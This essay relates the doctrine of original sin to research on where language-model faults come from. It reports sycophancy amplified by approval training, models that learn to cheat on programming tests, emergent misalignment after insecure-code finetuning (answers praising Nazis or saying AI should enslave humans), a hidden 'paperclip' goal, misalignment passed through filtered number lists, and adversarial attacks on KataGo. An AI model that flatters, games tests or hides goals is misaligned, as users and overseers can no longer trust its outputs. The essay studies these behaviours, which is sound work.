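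The researchers then gave all four models the same further training to turn them into assistants. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text still chose wrongly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one given good examples. Even the model given bad examples did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a fault may be easier to train away if the model's earlier training included many examples of it. They trained each version only once and did not use the large-scale reinforcement learning that companies now rely on. The models also only had to choose between two answers, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

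These results support the claim that flaws reach machines through the human record, but the flaws differ somewhat from those McKenzie describes. He thinks the machine copies a fallen creature. A model that learns from stories about HAL copies a fictional fallen machine, so it picks up people's fears about machines more than their conduct. Even a society of very good people might produce a badly behaved model if they wrote only frightening science fiction.

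The experiment also supports the idea that Pelagius's view is roughly right for machines, since better examples led to better choices. Adding good examples did more than removing bad ones. Many of the good documents described an AI that considered the wrong action and then rejected it. A model cannot learn to do this from text that never mentions the temptation. Christian teachers have long used stories this way, such as the one in Genesis 39 where Joseph refuses to sleep with his master's wife.

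### Swapping the later training

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used less compute to separate the effects of the two stages. They started with two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, whose developers had used different collections of example answers to teach them to follow instructions. They trained each model on its own collection and, separately, on the other's, then tested the resulting models for 32 biases that psychologists have found in people. If the biases came from the example answers, models trained on the same collection should have similar biases, but if they came from pretraining, each model should keep its biases whichever collection it was trained on.

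Pretraining mattered more than the example answers. The researchers measured how neatly the models fell into groups on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping them by pretraining scored 0.10, by example answers 0.03, and at random 0.01. Even 0.10 is low, and repeating the same training from a different random start also changed the scores somewhat. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers compared versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral.

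We should expect this if models get their biases from the human record, but OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, so the design could be responsible. One result counts against simple copying. People are more willing to accept a valid argument when they already believe its conclusion. After its usual training, T5 scored 0.50 for this bias, where 1 is the strongest possible, while OLMo scored −0.32, the reverse of the human pattern, even though both had learned from human writing. We therefore can't predict which way a machine will err just from knowing that it learned from fallen people.

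### How a faithful copy can exaggerate

Some biases are stronger in models than in people, but this can happen without the model adding any corruption of its own. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 stories about a surgeon, of which 700 call the surgeon "he" and 300 "she", with no other clues to the surgeon's gender. If it learns these proportions perfectly, it will give "he" a probability of 70 per cent.

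The model's output depends on how the developers have it choose words. If it samples, which means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 700 of its next 1,000 surgeons will be men. If it always picks the most likely word, all 1,000 will be men. Developers can also choose something in between, commonly by raising the probabilities to a power before sampling. Squaring 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.49 and 0.09, so about 84 per cent of the surgeons will be men.

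McKenzie thought computers would copy human fallenness infallibly. This model learned the human pattern without error, yet it can still write something more one-sided than anything it learned from. The extra bias comes from a setting an engineer chose, perhaps to make the answers more consistent.

The same setting can also remove a vice. If 30 per cent of replies to beginners' questions on a forum are rude, a model that always picks the more common kind of reply will never be rude to a beginner. Choosing the most likely answer exaggerates what most people do and hides what a minority do, whether good or bad. A theologian who expects machines to magnify sin would have to explain why they would not also magnify common decency.

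### Where flattery comes from

Sycophancy seems the easiest chatbot fault to blame on human approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, tracked a model while its developers trained it to score well with a reward model. The model became more likely to flatter users about their work and to give the answers they seemed to want, though there was no clear trend in how often it repeated their mistakes. The same team also examined a collection of human ratings and, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), found that agreeing with the user was among the best predictors of which answer a rater would prefer.

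In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users found absurdly flattering. The newsletter item *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI blamed too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened the influence of other reward models that kept flattery in check. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it in trials. The company restored an earlier version within days.

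Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how this can happen. Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user over one that corrects him 60 per cent of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A reward model that has learned this preference exactly will score agreement a little higher. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power β, where β is how hard the developers push for high scores. A model that started by agreeing half the time will agree 60 per cent of the time when β is 1, the same rate as the raters, but 77 per cent when β is 3 and 88 per cent when it is 5.

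Multiplying the odds has little effect if the model hardly ever agreed with mistaken users before training. A model that agreed 1 per cent of the time would reach only about 7 per cent when β is 5, and one that never agreed would still never agree. On this analysis, training on approval makes flattery more common only if the model has already learned some.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang (2026) looked for an earlier source of sycophancy by measuring it in three ways at each main training stage of three models whose developers had published their training methods. Sycophancy was usually well established after pretraining and training on example answers, before any training on preferences. Yang concludes that preferences are probably not the main cause. One earlier study found sycophancy in pretrained models, but another did not find it in OpenAI's. Yang and Shapira's team can both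 be right if models pick up sycophancy early and training on approval strengthens it.

Yang's results suggest that models partly copy flattery from people, as well as developing it in response to raters' vanity. The written record contains plenty of flattery by courtiers, salesmen and nervous employees, and a model can learn from it before raters see any of its answers. This fits the doctrine of sin better than an explanation based on raters alone, because both people who flatter and people who enjoy flattery have contributed. Even if a company recruited raters with no vanity, it could still have some flattery to remove.

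### When one fault brings others

"Whoever is dishonest with very little will also be dishonest with much," Jesus says in Luke 16:10. Something similar can happen in language models. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment first published in February 2025. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

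The researchers then asked it questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideas or gave dangerous advice. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. Betley's team call this emergent misalignment, because researchers use "emergent" for new and unexpected behaviour that appears only in sufficiently large or capable models.

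They also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for the security holes, for instance for teaching. This model did not go on to praise Nazis, so the code alone cannot have caused the wider misconduct. The researchers suggest that the misconduct depended on the intention the answers seemed to express.

In November 2025, Anthropic found a related pattern in models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. The models also began to misbehave in other ways, but less so when their instructions described cheating as permitted. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had already used this idea as a remedy in *Inoculation Prompting*. When they expected training examples to teach a bad habit, such as writing code that works only on the test cases, they changed the instructions to ask for that habit. The model then picked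 up less of the habit and still learned most of the useful skills. This remedy may be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common fixes can leave misconduct in place until something in a prompt triggers it.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, attribute the pattern to human moral associations in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns in pretraining what kinds of people do which things. Someone who hides a security hole in a stranger's program is probably malicious, and malicious people do other harm too, so training on the hidden holes makes the model write more like a malicious person. Someone who supplies a faulty program because a teacher asked for one is only being helpful. They compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying, which teaches him to bully, and praising him for playing a bully in the school play, which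 teaches him to act.

Some direct evidence supports this. Marks and colleagues cite a study that found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that controls much of the misconduct. The misconduct increased when the researchers strengthened this pattern and decreased when they weakened it. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from disreputable characters in ordinary text. The model seems to have learned a general idea of a bad character from human writing, and the insecure code seems to bring it out.

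If this is right, the experiments restore part of the argument on McKenzie's side. Machines' faults can be connected because people have written about them as connected, even though no single inherited condition causes them all. A developer who teaches a model one dishonest habit may end up with several. The connection is looser than in original sin, though, since a few words of explanation in the instructions can largely keep one fault from leading to others.

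*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes another experiment, which is harder to explain by human associations. The researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the California penal code section on murder). Other models trained on the remaining lists could still become misaligned, although a person would not learn malice from reading them.

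Machines had seemed to get their faults by imitation rather than propagation, to use the Council of Trent's terms, but here one model passed a bad disposition to another without any visible bad example. This is not original sin, because the parent was a machine and the child was guilty of nothing. But it does weaken the hope that developers can keep a model good by checking its training examples for bad content, at least when another model wrote them.

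### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues apply their explanation to much more than insecure code. In pretraining, they say, a model learns to continue the words of many characters, including real people, people in novels and imaginary robots. Later training picks out one character, the helpful assistant, and refines it. In their view, a person talking to a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

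The authors think this explains why chatbots so often seem human. When asked why people crave sugar, one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another, which was running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Google's Gemini has written as if it were panicking during a game of Pokémon, and it played worse when it did. Developers probably didn't train the models to do these things on purpose.

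The character can also come from stories about AI. The researchers wrote the start of a response for Claude Opus 4, with words about hiding its secret goal, and the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. Philosophers have for years used a machine obsessed with paperclips as an example of dangerous AI, and Anthropic had no reason to train Claude to have that goal. The model evidently produced a goal that people expect a villainous AI to have.

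If this account is right, a language model is an image of many people at once, good and bad, and training determines which of them the user meets. The model might have learned equally well to write as Francis of Assisi or as the managers who turned away qualified women. Human sin then explains why a model can imitate bad characters, but not why a particular chatbot resembles one. That depends on what its developers rewarded, so they bear more responsibility than they would if every machine inherited the damage automatically.

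The account is hard to test because it can also explain faults that don't look human. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that the sum was correct, then answered "No". This resembles the bias towards "no" that Cheung's team found in moral questions. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to write a sensible character and failed, as a novelist who is bad at chemistry might give a scientist a foolish line. That may be true, but if humanlike faults are attributed to the character and all others to the model's incompetence as its author, almost no fault could count against the account. The Reformed premise that sin damages every faculty has much the same problem.

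One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments suggests that training can add something the pretrained model lacked. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that ended just before the result of a coin toss. Heads meant the task would be an easy probability problem, and tails meant it would be writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, not answer it, and it gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. It consistently favoured the task it preferred over fifty versions of the experiment, while the same model before its later training usually put the chances at about even. The researchers don't claim that their account is complete, and they think it could become less useful as companies do more of this later training.

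### Go without human teachers

The clearest case of a machine fault not copied from people comes from Go, the East Asian board game. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict strong human players' moves and then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules but no human games. It began by playing at random and learned only from games against itself. It won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

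Its success suggests that human games had been holding the program back. A Reformed theologian could take this as a small confirmation, since a machine that learned nothing from fallen players played better than one that did. But the machines that taught themselves also had faults of their own.

KataGo, a later program that also learned from self-play, is far stronger than any human professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to find KataGo's weaknesses. It could capture a large ring of KataGo's stones by gradually surrounding it, because KataGo failed to protect the ring until it was too late. The attack worked even when KataGo examined millions of positions before each move. One of the researchers, a good Go player, learned the attack himself and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

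KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new version of the attack still won 65 per cent of its games against a program with this defence. After the developer added more positions, another version of the attack won 56 per cent of its games against the updated program, even when the program used much more computation on each move. The researchers describe the positions as "easy for a human to navigate correctly".

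KataGo did not learn this blunder from human players, so Dorobantu is right that a very capable machine can fail in ways that people would not. DeepMind had retired AlphaGo years before anyone found the trick, so we don't know whether learning from human games would have protected it. If it would have, then training a machine on what people have done can prevent some flaws as well as introduce others.

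A defender of inherited flaws could reply that the doctrine of sin concerns moral failings, and losing a group of stones at Go is not one. But the same kind of learning could produce faults that look moral. A program rewarded for passing tests may discover by trial and error that it can pass them by tampering with them. People would recognise that as cheating, even if the program had never encountered an example of it. So a fault can resemble a human one simply because cheating brings rewards to machines as it does to people.

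McKenzie could still trace KataGo's blunder to its makers, who failed to foresee it. But they failed because nobody can foresee everything, and Niebuhr insisted that being limited is not the same as being sinful. Faults that a machine has because its makers are limited would have occurred even if Adam had never fallen.
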